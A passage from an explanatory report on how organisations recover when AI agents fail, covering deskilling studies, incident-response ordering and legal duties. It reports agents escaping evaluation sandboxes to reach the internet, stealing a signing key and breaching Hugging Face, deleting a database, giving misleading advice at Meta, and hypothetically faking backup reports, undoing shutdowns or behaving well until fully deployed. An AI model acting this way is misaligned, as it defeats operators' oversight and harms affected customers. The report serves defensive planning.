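Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

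| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. Other results also point away from lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

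Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two main studies can be reconciled if any loss of skill is temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The last Norwegian phase also took months, so an early dip could have disappeared in the average. If an agent fails in the middle of a working week, its operators are in a similar position to the Polish doctors, and they may have to finish the repair before their skill returns.

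In both countries, the doctors still handled the camera and removed growths themselves, while the AI only pointed them out. The booking firm's agent does the entire job, so the firm's staff get far less practice than any of these doctors did.

### Programmers and students who lost their assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them. In this trial, from a research programme at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

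The AI group was not significantly faster, and it scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to debug.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Four who repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code averaged 24% and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

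The trial is strong evidence about learning because it assigned the AI at random. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff, since nobody in it had an old skill to lose and the quiz followed within minutes. It applies most directly to a new employee who joins after the agent has taken over server repairs. That person might watch the agent work for a year and still be unable to find a fault alone.

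*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people lost their AI assistant partway through a task. In one, 667 people worked on fraction problems, and about half of them could get answers from GPT-5 at first. After losing the assistant, this group solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. In a similar experiment with reading questions, the figures were 76% and 89%.

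People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results probably reflect effort and habit more than lost knowledge. People who had taken direct answers from the assistant solved 65% of the last problems, compared with 89% of those who had ignored it and 77% of those who never had one. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, which suggests that they started with similar skill. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so Liu and colleagues caution that the differences between users are not necessarily an effect of AI.

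Managers can easily miss a loss of skill among staff who use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they could afterwards without it. The effect on skill also varies between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI use to slower improvement, except among those on the rosters of elite contests.

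There is much less controlled evidence on people who respond to incidents. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated control room, and one group of 23 had an AI adviser. That design can show whether the adviser helps, but not what happens when people lose one they are used to. A useful trial would let on-call engineers work with an agent for six months, then switch it off during a simulated outage and time the repair.

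### Reed's claim about recovery times

J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the company Chime, applied Bainbridge's argument to AI in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk to software engineers. According to InfoQ's summary, over-reliance on AI can double recovery times.

Reed's own claim is narrower and rests on a single incident that other engineers had shared. A company was running Java and Go versions of the same service, and the Go version was mishandling some data. The team asked an AI to translate the missing code from Java to Go. The AI's code caused a second incident, and the clean-up took days. Reed estimated that this made the incident two to three times as long, but added, "I can't prove that."

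The estimate compares the real repair with a hypothetical one. The person who wrote the Go service had also left, and the remaining staff barely knew the language. Without AI, they might have been just as slow, or they might have brought in someone who knew Go. Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would have brought in a Go programmer if the team had mentioned the AI. Advising responders to say when they are using AI and what for is sensible whether or not the estimate is right.

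Reed also cites a study of nurses, which has better numbers. The nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. This supports the idea that AI can make a bad situation much worse, but the study concerns bad advice rather than lost skill, and it did not measure recovery times. "Double" is therefore a plausible figure for one bad incident, but nobody has shown that it holds on average.

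### Departed, overwhelmed and misled staff

Manual practice would not have helped Reed's team much, because the team was a person short. A firm that blames every slow repair on lost skill will buy training even when it needs something else.

| What the staff lacked | Example at the booking firm | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A developer once restored databases but has forgotten how | Regular practice |
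| The right person | Only the departed engineer knew which service must start first | A second person who knows, and written procedures |
| Time | The agent sends wrong refunds faster than anyone can read them | An automatic limit or stop |
| True information | The agent reports that last night's backup worked, and it did not | A check that does not depend on the agent |

After an incident, the firm can find out which of these applied by giving the same people a copy of the broken system, accurate information and a whole day to repair it. If they succeed, they had the skill, and the cause was the pace or the false information. If they fail but the former engineer could repair it, the firm depended on one person's knowledge.

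Training cannot make people fast enough for every failure. Bainbridge wrote that failures lasting only seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that well-drilled manual reactions can at best gain some time in slower ones. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so skilled staff could have helped only afterwards. People who haven't been following a system also need time to work out what is happening. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an engineer woken at 3 a.m. can't prepare this way.

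Automation can mislead people by hiding a fault as well as by reporting something false. Reed describes autopilots that correct for a damaged rudder until they reach their limit and then switch off. The plane, which had seemed to be flying normally, suddenly veers. An agent might similarly hide a fault by restarting a failing program every ten minutes for a month. When the agent can no longer keep up, staff have to deal with a fault that looks new but is already advanced.

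### The wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, people at Meta reportedly acted on an AI agent's wrong advice and exposed some of the company's private code. According to *Meta Sev 1 AI Agent Breach*, an anonymous account that names no sources, the agent posted the advice where staff treated its output as authoritative. Meta reportedly declared a "Sev 1", a label for a serious incident, on 18 March. These details remain unconfirmed, and the account omits the advice itself and how long the exposure lasted.

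If the account is right, the agent did not need access to the code to expose it, because people with access did what it suggested. Limits on the agent's permissions would not have stopped them. The staff may well have had the skill they needed. The case illustrates how an agent can mislead staff, but it does not count as a recovery-disabling failure because nothing in the account suggests that the advice hindered the repair.

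The same thing could do much more damage during a repair. Suppose the booking firm's agent tells a tired developer that the newest backup is corrupt and that deleting it will free the space needed to restore an older one. The developer has the authority to delete it, and does. *Meta Sev 1 AI Agent Breach* recommends that a person review an agent's advice before it goes out, but that helps only if the reviewer checks the facts. Gan and Gan cite research in which experts also followed an automated aid's incorrect advice, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A firmer rule would forbid deleting anything during a repair on an agent's word alone. In this example, the developer could open the backup and see within a few minutes whether it was corrupt.

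### Measured practice in reactors and cockpits

The law sets a minimum amount of practice in some industries. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, according to Gan and Gan. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

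Such rules work only if someone counts the hours of practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after a rise in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots were doing this. Counting hours is not enough, though, because a person can sit through a shift and learn little. Gan and Gan would set the minimum by testing what people can do without the tool.

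The booking firm cannot spare anyone for 56 hours a quarter, but it can copy the structure. One morning a month, two employees could take over server maintenance from the agent, installing the updates, reading the logs and restoring one table from a backup by hand. Anyone who misses three months would do the next session with a colleague watching. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

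Rare faults won't come up on routine mornings, so the firm also needs drills without AI. A colleague could break a test copy of the system without telling the others how, then time the repair. Bainbridge notes that even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but practicing fast reactions requires a realistic one. Drills can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so they should teach a general method, such as finding the last state that worked and changing one thing at a time.

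Between drills, staff can keep some practice while still using the agent, for example by writing down their own diagnosis of each fault before reading the agent's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites earlier work in which assistants that withheld direct answers prevented a loss of performance, although their users still did no better than people who had never used AI.

### Written procedures and minimum staffing

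A written procedure preserves some of what a departing employee knows. It should cover where the backups are, which service to start first, whom to call and how to tell that each step has worked. The firm needs a printed copy because no one can read one stored on the failed servers. Once a year, someone who didn't write the procedure should follow it without asking the agent and mark every place where they get stuck.

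Procedures go out of date because no one treats updating them as urgent. At the company in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), engineers were expected to update procedures after incidents, but nobody enforced this and active problems came first. In the study, an AI agent proposed updates and eight on-call engineers reviewed them. This is a good use of an agent, as long as a person tests the changes and the agent cannot access the finished copy.

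Even good procedures cannot replace judgement. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

The firm also needs enough people who can do the work. If each trained person is reachable 70% of the time, a firm with only one has no help 30% of the time. With two, that falls to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and with three, to about 3%. This assumes that absences are independent, which they would not be during a company outing or a flu outbreak. Two trained employees and an outside contractor would be a reasonable minimum for a firm of twelve.

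Hiring after the failure is too late. Suppose that staff without practice lose 10% of their skill each month and that a trainee takes four months to become useful. At the start of the fourth month, the existing staff have 0.9³, or 73%, of their original skill. To still be able to do the work then, they would have to start with 1/0.73, or about 1.37 times, the skill it requires. Gan and Gan use this example to show that a promise to retrain people is no substitute for keeping them trained. The loss rate is invented, and doing the work by hand during the outage would slow the decline.

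### What practice costs, and why firms stop paying

If two people at the booking firm each spend four hours a month on manual work, at 60 dollars an hour, the practice costs 5,760 dollars a year. Under the earlier figures, recovery-disabling incidents cause an average of 40 hours of downtime a year, which costs 20,000 dollars at 500 dollars an hour. The practice pays for itself if it shortens those repairs by about 29%. That seems achievable for a firm where nobody remembers how to restore the database, and much less likely where the staff already know how.

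Better automation makes this spending look less necessary. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automatic checker to find errors, and sets its spending to minimise its total expected costs.

| Automatic checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
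| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops all routine practice, because extra human skill adds so little on an ordinary day. It does so even though it bears the full cost of its errors and foresees the loss of skill. After ten periods of rebuilding, it again finds 71.5% of errors, but most repairs cannot wait that long. The percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. Still, the model shows that an organisation that only minimises its average costs may end up with nobody able to take over, so it has to decide separately how much skill it wants in an emergency. Keeping enough skill to find half the errors at any time raises costs by about 15% with the best checker and does not raise them with the other two.

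Staff can also work more cautiously while the checker is down. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the share of errors found at the start of the failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6% in the organisation with the best checker. For the booking firm, this could mean holding every refund that looks even slightly unusual until the agent is back.

### When people are too slow to repair the system

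People may soon be unable to repair AI systems, however much they practise. Agents already produce more records than a person can read, and they may come to build systems that no employee has ever understood. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. On this view, manual practice teaches staff an obsolete skill, and the money would be better spent on a second AI system that can repair the first.

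This is right for some of the work. Gan and Gan's model gives no general reason to maximise the share of work that people do. They accept other forms of protection, such as a second checking system, outside experts, or a pause in the service. Hugging Face's responders needed an AI model to read their logs. If a spare agent from another developer can rebuild the booking firm's servers in ten minutes, nobody should spend two days doing it by hand.

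Someone still has to decide which agent to trust, when to stop it and which losses to accept. If the firm can restore either Monday's complete records or Wednesday's partial ones, the choice depends on what the dentists need. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

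The authority to take over is of little use to staff who cannot tell whether a repair has worked. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. An employee who couldn't rebuild the database can phone five dentists and compare their appointments for tomorrow with the restored diary. This check covers only what people can see, so it would miss a hidden administrator account or a fault that appears next month. To find those, the firm needs a specialist or a tool that shares nothing with the agent.

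Staff may therefore eventually need to keep only the skills to stop the agent, get into the accounts, start a clean copy and test the result. A firm that can't find two people to do even that should give the agent less control. Bainbridge took the same position on failures that happen too fast for any person to handle. Nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

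## Running a response with damaged tools

Staff who can stop an agent, get into the accounts, start a clean copy and test the result still have to decide what to do first. Doing these steps in the wrong order can undo the work. For example, if they change the passwords while the agent can still read them, they have to change them all again.

### Nine steps and their order

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
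|---|---|
| 1. Move to an out-of-band channel | The agent or an intruder may be reading the normal one |
| 2. Name one person who decides | Otherwise two people may give opposite orders |
| 3. Stop or isolate the system | The damage grows until somebody does |
| 4. Copy the evidence | The rebuild will erase it |
| 5. Secure the keys that issue other credentials | Whoever holds them can create access faster than staff can remove it |
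| 6. Rebuild from known-good copies | New passwords are safe only on machines the agent does not control |
| 7. Replace the remaining credentials | An old one may open the rebuilt system |
| 8. Return service in stages | A fault that survived the repair then reaches few customers |
| 9. Watch for re-entry | The repair may have missed something |

The first two steps should take minutes. Someone who sees an agent deleting files should stop it before calling anybody, so the firm must give them permission in advance. SANS recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that somebody hold shutdown authority before an incident starts.

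### Communicating outside the damaged system

Perry and colleagues describe a recovery team that coordinates by instant message while an attacker, logged in as one of its members, reads everything. They suggest giving responders new laptops and a new messaging service. A team can begin with notecards on a wall and add an outside service once it knows no member's computer is compromised. Hugging Face faced this risk in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's agents had a working token for Hugging Face's messaging platform by the evening of 11 July.

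An agent with no hostile purpose can interfere too. The booking firm's agent is instructed to keep the servers healthy, so if it reads that a developer is about to switch one off, it may switch the server back on.

The firm could use a group chat on employees' own phones, with accounts registered to their personal numbers across at least two phone networks. It also needs a printed list of numbers for the staff, the hosting company, the second supplier and the payment company. Anyone who gets an unexpected call during a repair should call back on the printed number, since a caller can imitate a colleague. Nobody should send passwords through the group.

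### Who decides

The person in charge does not have to be the best engineer. Microsoft describes an incident commander who draws on the experts' advice and whose authority everyone understands. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson et al., 2025, SP 800-61 revision 3) calls for a written policy that states which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. At the booking firm, the owner could make the decisions, a developer could do the repair, and a third person could take notes and answer the dentists. Perry and colleagues also recommend that different people handle the investigation and the restoration, but a firm of twelve would need outside help to do this.

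Restarting needs as much care as stopping. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders of its response understood what the agents' message board was for. To settle such questions in advance, the company is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan. The protocol will assign severity levels to warning signs, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised contact between agents, and set a response for each level. It will also specify which teams take part and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing the severity levels, and it has not said who will hold each of these rights.

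IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends similar thresholds, and also recommends that staff investigate before restoring an agent's access. If OpenAI had followed that rule, it might have connected the July outage with the forbidden internet access that another team had noticed in May.

Someone must also decide whom to warn. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name.

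### When two steps conflict

Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold evidence such as the agent's latest instructions. On rented servers, staff can often suspend the machine instead, which freezes the agent and keeps the memory. Cutting the network connection also preserves the memory, but an agent running on the machine can keep deleting the machine's files.

If neither is possible and the damage is still growing, the firm should stop the agent before copying the disk. In the refund run, waiting 20 minutes to copy the disk would have cost about 1,200 dollars. After a deletion has finished, copying first causes a delay but no further damage.

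Stopping an attack can also conflict with understanding it. Perry and colleagues report that responders generally agree that a team should learn everything about an attack before ejecting the attacker. In their example, a team rebuilds six compromised machines without knowing how the attack began. The attacker, watching from a seventh, sees the six go offline and starts destroying the rest. The advice doesn't apply when the attacker is already stealing or destroying something.

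That exception will cover more cases when the attacker is an AI system. SANS estimates that AI systems gain permissions and move between machines roughly 47 times as fast as human benchmarks. At that rate, an hour's wait gives an agent as much progress as a person would make in about two days of continuous work. SANS sells security training and assembled the figure from other organisations' research, but waiting would be dangerous even at a tenth of that speed. An organisation whose own agent is at fault has another reason to act at once if it knows where every copy is running, because it can stop them all together without missing any.

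Some responders deliberately leave an attacker active in a decoy system to gather evidence. NIST warns that the attacker could use the delay to reach other systems, and recommends discussing the plan with the legal department first.

Securing the keys means replacing the signing key, which logs every customer out, so the best time to do it is while the service is already down.

Normal automation can undo emergency fixes. An engineer may block an attacker by changing a router's settings by hand, and the system that updates routers may then overwrite the change. Perry and colleagues advise pausing the automatic updates and setting a reminder to turn them back on. A maintenance agent could also undo a fix by "correcting" a setting it does not recognise, so staff should write down every temporary fix and keep the agent off until they have made the fix permanent.

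### When rebuilding beats investigating

Rebuilding a system avoids the search for every harmful change, but it can take longer than cleaning. Suppose cleaning takes c hours, rebuilding takes b hours, and staff who clean have a chance m of missing something, which causes a further outage of D hours. Cleaning is quicker on average if

c + mD < b

If cleaning takes the booking firm 4 hours, rebuilding takes 10, and a second outage would last 30, cleaning is better only while m, the chance of missing at least one change, is below (10 − 4)/30, or 20%. Suppose staff have a 95% chance of finding each change. They would miss at least one of four changes 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴) and at least one of five 23% of the time, so the firm should clean if there were four or fewer changes and rebuild if there were more. In practice staff seldom know how many changes were made, and they should assume the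 number is large if an agent has held administrator access.

Evidence left by an AI agent can also be misleading. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) prefers rebuilding from known-good images to reconstructing steps that the agent may have hallucinated. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the alliance's post-mortem, makes the same argument for SANS.

This advice appeared in late July 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed that agents had reached the internet through its rebuilt server within two days. Both the advice and the formula above wrongly assume that a rebuild always works. A rebuild removes whatever the agent left behind, but it can leave open the route the agent used to get in.

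Investigation and rebuilding can run in parallel if the investigators first work out how the agent got its access, when the damage began, and what left the system, and leave the full timeline for later. The rebuilders need to know how the agent got its access so they can decide what to change, and when the damage began so they can choose a backup. Staff can rebuild a server from its code, but they need a backup to restore a customer's appointments. Perry and colleagues suggest looking through old monitoring data for a sudden shift, which would rule out at least the backups made since then. If no good backup survives, staff will have to repair the data record by record.

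Investigation should come first if no trustworthy copy exists, or if the damaged machine holds the only copy of something. A business may need to keep a compromised database running on an isolated network while it moves the data elsewhere. Perry and colleagues warn that people forget such machines and later reconnect them, and recommend labeling them with highly visible stickers. They also ask what would happen if a move planned for two weeks took six months.

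### The booking firm, hour by hour

Suppose the agent deletes the database at 02:00 on a Tuesday. The table shows how the repair would proceed under the firm's original design and under one with separated backups, logs and accounts. The times are invented.

| Step | Original design | Separated design |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Tue 08:00: dentists telephone | Tue 02:20: a second test booking fails and the monitoring service calls a developer |
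| Change channel, name who decides | 08:30: company email is down, so staff use their own phones; the owner takes charge | 02:30: the owner takes charge by phone |
| Stop the agent | 09:00: the hosting company rings the owner back and switches off every server | 02:45: a developer uses the emergency account to suspend the servers and revoke the agent's credential |
| Copy the evidence | 09:15: the hosting company agrees to keep the disks and its list of requests | 03:15: staff copy the disks and open the second supplier's logs |
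| Secure the keys | Thu 09:00: the hosting company accepts the owner's proof of identity | 03:45: staff replace the signing key from a clean laptop |
| Rebuild | Tue 18:00: the three-week-old copy runs on a newly rented server; Thu–Fri: staff rebuild the main servers | 04:00–06:30: staff build new servers at the second supplier and load the midnight copy |
| Replace credentials | Fri afternoon | 06:30–08:00 |
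| Return service | Tue 18:00: old appointments, to read only; Wed of the next week, 10:00: full service | 08:00: three dentists; 09:00: everyone, without refunds or the agent |
| Watch for re-entry | Two weeks | Two weeks |

Restoring full service takes 200 hours with the original design and 7 with the separated one, and only about the last hour of those 7 falls in the dentists' working day. The same people do the work in both cases. With the original design, they spend two days waiting to prove who the owner is and most of the remaining time re-entering three weeks of bookings from confirmation emails and payment records, while with the separated design they re-enter two hours of bookings.

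In the original column, the firm rents a new server on Tuesday, two days before it can secure its keys. The firm can safely break the order here because the new account shares no password, key or email address with the old one. It should also use its first call to ask whether the hosting company holds a copy that customers cannot see. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club got their data back from such copies, but the table covers a case where no such copy exists.

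If the firm could make only one of the changes, it should separate the backups. It could then run last night's copy at the second supplier by Tuesday evening, even while locked out of its servers. An emergency account alone would avoid the two days of waiting, but the firm would still have to do all the retyping.

The 7-hour repair depends on a developer answering the phone at 02:20 and on the logs indicating an accident. If the logs showed a login that nobody recognised, the midnight copy might contain an intruder's changes. The firm would then have to find out when the intruder got in, and could offer only a read-only diary until it did.

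### Returning service and watching for re-entry

A staged return starts with the functions where a mistake would do the least harm. The booking firm could start with a diary that dentists can read but not change, then accept bookings, then payments, and bring back the agent last. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends turning AI features back on gradually, with more approvals and monitoring than before.

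When Microsoft repairs one of its AI systems, responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the fix to similar cases over the next 24 hours, and correct the underlying model or filter later.

OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how long to watch. Agents got back onto the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuild, and others regained administrator access six days after the theft of the signing key. A two-week watch would have covered both intervals, although one incident is a weak basis for a rule. Staff should look for new administrator accounts, attempts to use old credentials, and traffic to places the system has no reason to contact. NIST recommends ending a recovery only when it meets set criteria, so the firm should write down its criteria before staff get tired.

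### What the guidance covers

After the break-in at Hugging Face, nearly 700 security chiefs joined a call with its response team and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Within a week, the alliance published advice with three deadlines. In the first week, organisations should list their riskiest agents and give each an emergency shutdown that works independently of the agent. Within a month, they should test recovery from known-good images and check that an AI model will analyse malicious code for them. Within three months, they should rehearse several incidents, including one in which their own agent attacks another company.

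SANS turned the same discussion into nine questions, most of which a team can answer by timing a task or saying yes or no. It asks how long replacing every credential would take and when the team last actually did it. It also asks whether the team could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or only that it had found no sign of tampering. The page also advertises courses, but a firm can use the questions without buying one. SANS found that Hugging Face mostly followed the standard response, but faster, which suggests that a firm can start from existing guidance.

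NIST's guide covers damage to backups, the login system and security software, and recommends that staff monitor the security software for tampering. It mentions a paper logbook as one way to record a response. However, it neither recommends a separate communication channel nor gives an order of work for a team locked out of its own systems. It also doesn't specify how long to investigate before restoring, noting only that the two aims compete. This flexibility suits a document for organisations of every size, but a small firm needs more specific guidance during an incident.

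The joint guide on AI agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stronger on preparation than on response. It recommends automatically cutting an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, barring agents from changing their own privileges, and regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those actually running. This comparison would help find forgotten copies. The guide's deployment advice covers response in one line, which recommends developing and testing procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise".

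The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026), written for governments and large enterprises, recommends that automated responses be narrow, reversible and approved in advance. These limits matter because an automated defence that locks accounts can shut out the people doing the repair.

For factories, power stations and other industrial sites, the joint guide refers readers to a separate document that CISA, the US cyber security agency, published with partners in December 2025. One of its four principles covers human oversight and failsafes, which are meant to let an AI component fail without disrupting critical operations. Industrial sites need this more than the booking firm does, because a chemical plant may need hours of active control to shut down safely, while a stopped booking server harms nobody directly.

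### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 covers only developers of the largest AI models.

| Subject | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Systems must record events automatically; providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months | No general duty |
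| Human oversight | People must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | No specific duty |
| Fallback plans | The Act names backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust | Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

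SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company has to check which date now applies to it. Separate duties for the largest general-purpose models, including incident reporting, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

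Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that has had a serious incident may not change the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes until the provider has informed the authorities. A provider that rebuilds at once could break this rule, so its checklist should put the call to the regulator just before the rebuild. It should also keep the old machines suspended and rebuild on new ones.

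SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke that behaviour are excluded. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether it qualified.

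Neither law requires a backup that the agent cannot reach, which is what the booking firm most needed. The firm's software is probably not high-risk, and the firm does not develop models. If it serves dentists in the EU, data protection law treats the accidental loss of patients' data as a breach. The firm would have to tell the dentists without undue delay, and the dentists would normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator. The firm would therefore need to have the dentists' contact details outside the deleted database.

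### Exercises that remove a tool

Many exercises are discussions around a table, which can reveal that two people both expect to be in charge but not that an emergency password has expired. To find problems like the expired password, someone has to take a tool away and let the others work without it.

| What the leader removes | What staff try to do | What they may discover |
|---|---|---|
| Company email and chat | Reach everyone and agree who decides | Half the printed numbers are out of date |
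| Ordinary administrator accounts | Suspend one server | The emergency account lacks that permission |
| The three newest backups | Restore an older one | The current software cannot read it |
| The agent and every AI assistant | Find a planted fault in the logs | Nobody can search the logs by hand |
| The developer who knows the system best | Start the services in order | The written procedure omits a step |

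The firm should use a copy of its system wherever it can, warn its suppliers, and give one person the power to end the exercise. The exercise leader should list everything removed and restore it afterwards. Suppliers should sometimes take part, as NIST recommends, because the booking firm's repair depends on how two of them respond when it phones.

After a few rounds, the leader can remove two tools at once, choosing a pair that the dependency table lists as independent. If losing one unexpectedly disables the other, the table is wrong. SANS also asks whether teams have rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. A firm with only two trained people would probably have to leave one incident waiting, so it helps to decide in advance which kind can wait.

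### What to measure

| Measure | Start the clock | Stop the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | At the first alert | When no copy of the agent is running |
| Time to replace every credential | When someone orders it | When every old credential fails |
| Time to restore | When the service fails | When customers can use it and staff have checked the data |
| Time without AI | When the AI is switched off | When staff first miss an essential task |

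The measured time to stop a model can depend heavily on the chosen end point. After OpenAI's first alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation and ten days to find the last running version of the research model's family. A company that recorded only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well its stop control works.

Restore times measured in tests that are too small are misleading. Perry and colleagues point out that small test systems do not strain the equipment realistically, and they advise against changing a recovery tool's speed settings unless staff regularly test it at full scale. The booking firm should therefore restore its whole database at least once a year.

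Unlike the other measures, the last one is better when the time is longer. The firm also needs to record how much slower the work becomes. If a refund takes six minutes by hand, 40 refunds take four hours, which one person can fit into a day. Processing 400 would take 40 hours, and the firm would miss the deadline it had promised its customers.

A few successful exercises are weak evidence that a team can restore the service on time. A team with only a 47% chance of doing so would still succeed in four exercises out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so a firm that runs one exercise a quarter could have a perfect year and still be about as likely to fail as to succeed in a real incident. The faults that staff find and fix in each exercise are more informative than the score, and the firm should record them next to the times.

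## Failures across many organisations at once

The booking firm's recovery plan depends on other companies having time to help. The hosting company has to check who the owner is, the second supplier has to rent out a server, and the contractor has to be free. PocketOS rebuilt its bookings partly from a payment company's records, and Rogers used its competitors' SIM cards. Such help becomes scarce if one fault strikes thousands of firms on the same night, and there may be none if the helpers use the same software.

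Suppose the hosting company can verify 40 locked-out customers a day. If a faulty update to a popular maintenance agent locks out 2,000 customers overnight, the last of them waits 50 days, even though each repair is no harder than before. If the hosting company's support staff rely on the same agent, they may be unable to verify anyone until they have repaired their own systems. R, the repair time without means of recovery, therefore grows with the number of firms that fail together, whereas the earlier downtime formula treated it as fixed.

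A firm's second supplier may look independent of its first, but if the first fails, all its customers may ask the second for servers on the same morning. The firm cannot see this shared demand in its own table of dependencies.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. No AI agent was involved, but the outage is useful evidence because one fault struck many organisations at once and much of the repair had to be done by hand.

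CrowdStrike soon had a corrected file, but many machines crashed at every start before they could download it. Somebody had to start each machine in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key, and some organisations reportedly kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July.

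If every repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or ten 10-hour days of work for 21,000 technicians. The real total was probably lower, since some machines recovered after several restarts. The fault affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. If it had affected 20 times as many, the same technicians would have needed 200 days.

This repair was easier than it might have been because the data on the machines was intact, the cause was known within hours, most of the world's phones and computers still worked, and the fault stayed fixed. Even so, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the system that assigns crews to flights then struggled with the backlog.

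CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Companies that provide AI models could do the same. If a changed model goes to 1% of customers first and a fault appears within a day, the other 99% keep working and some of them can help those affected. Staging gives less protection against a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as the end of the tax year, because everyone may have the new model by then. It would also fail against a model that behaves well until its release is complete.

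### Three layers of defence

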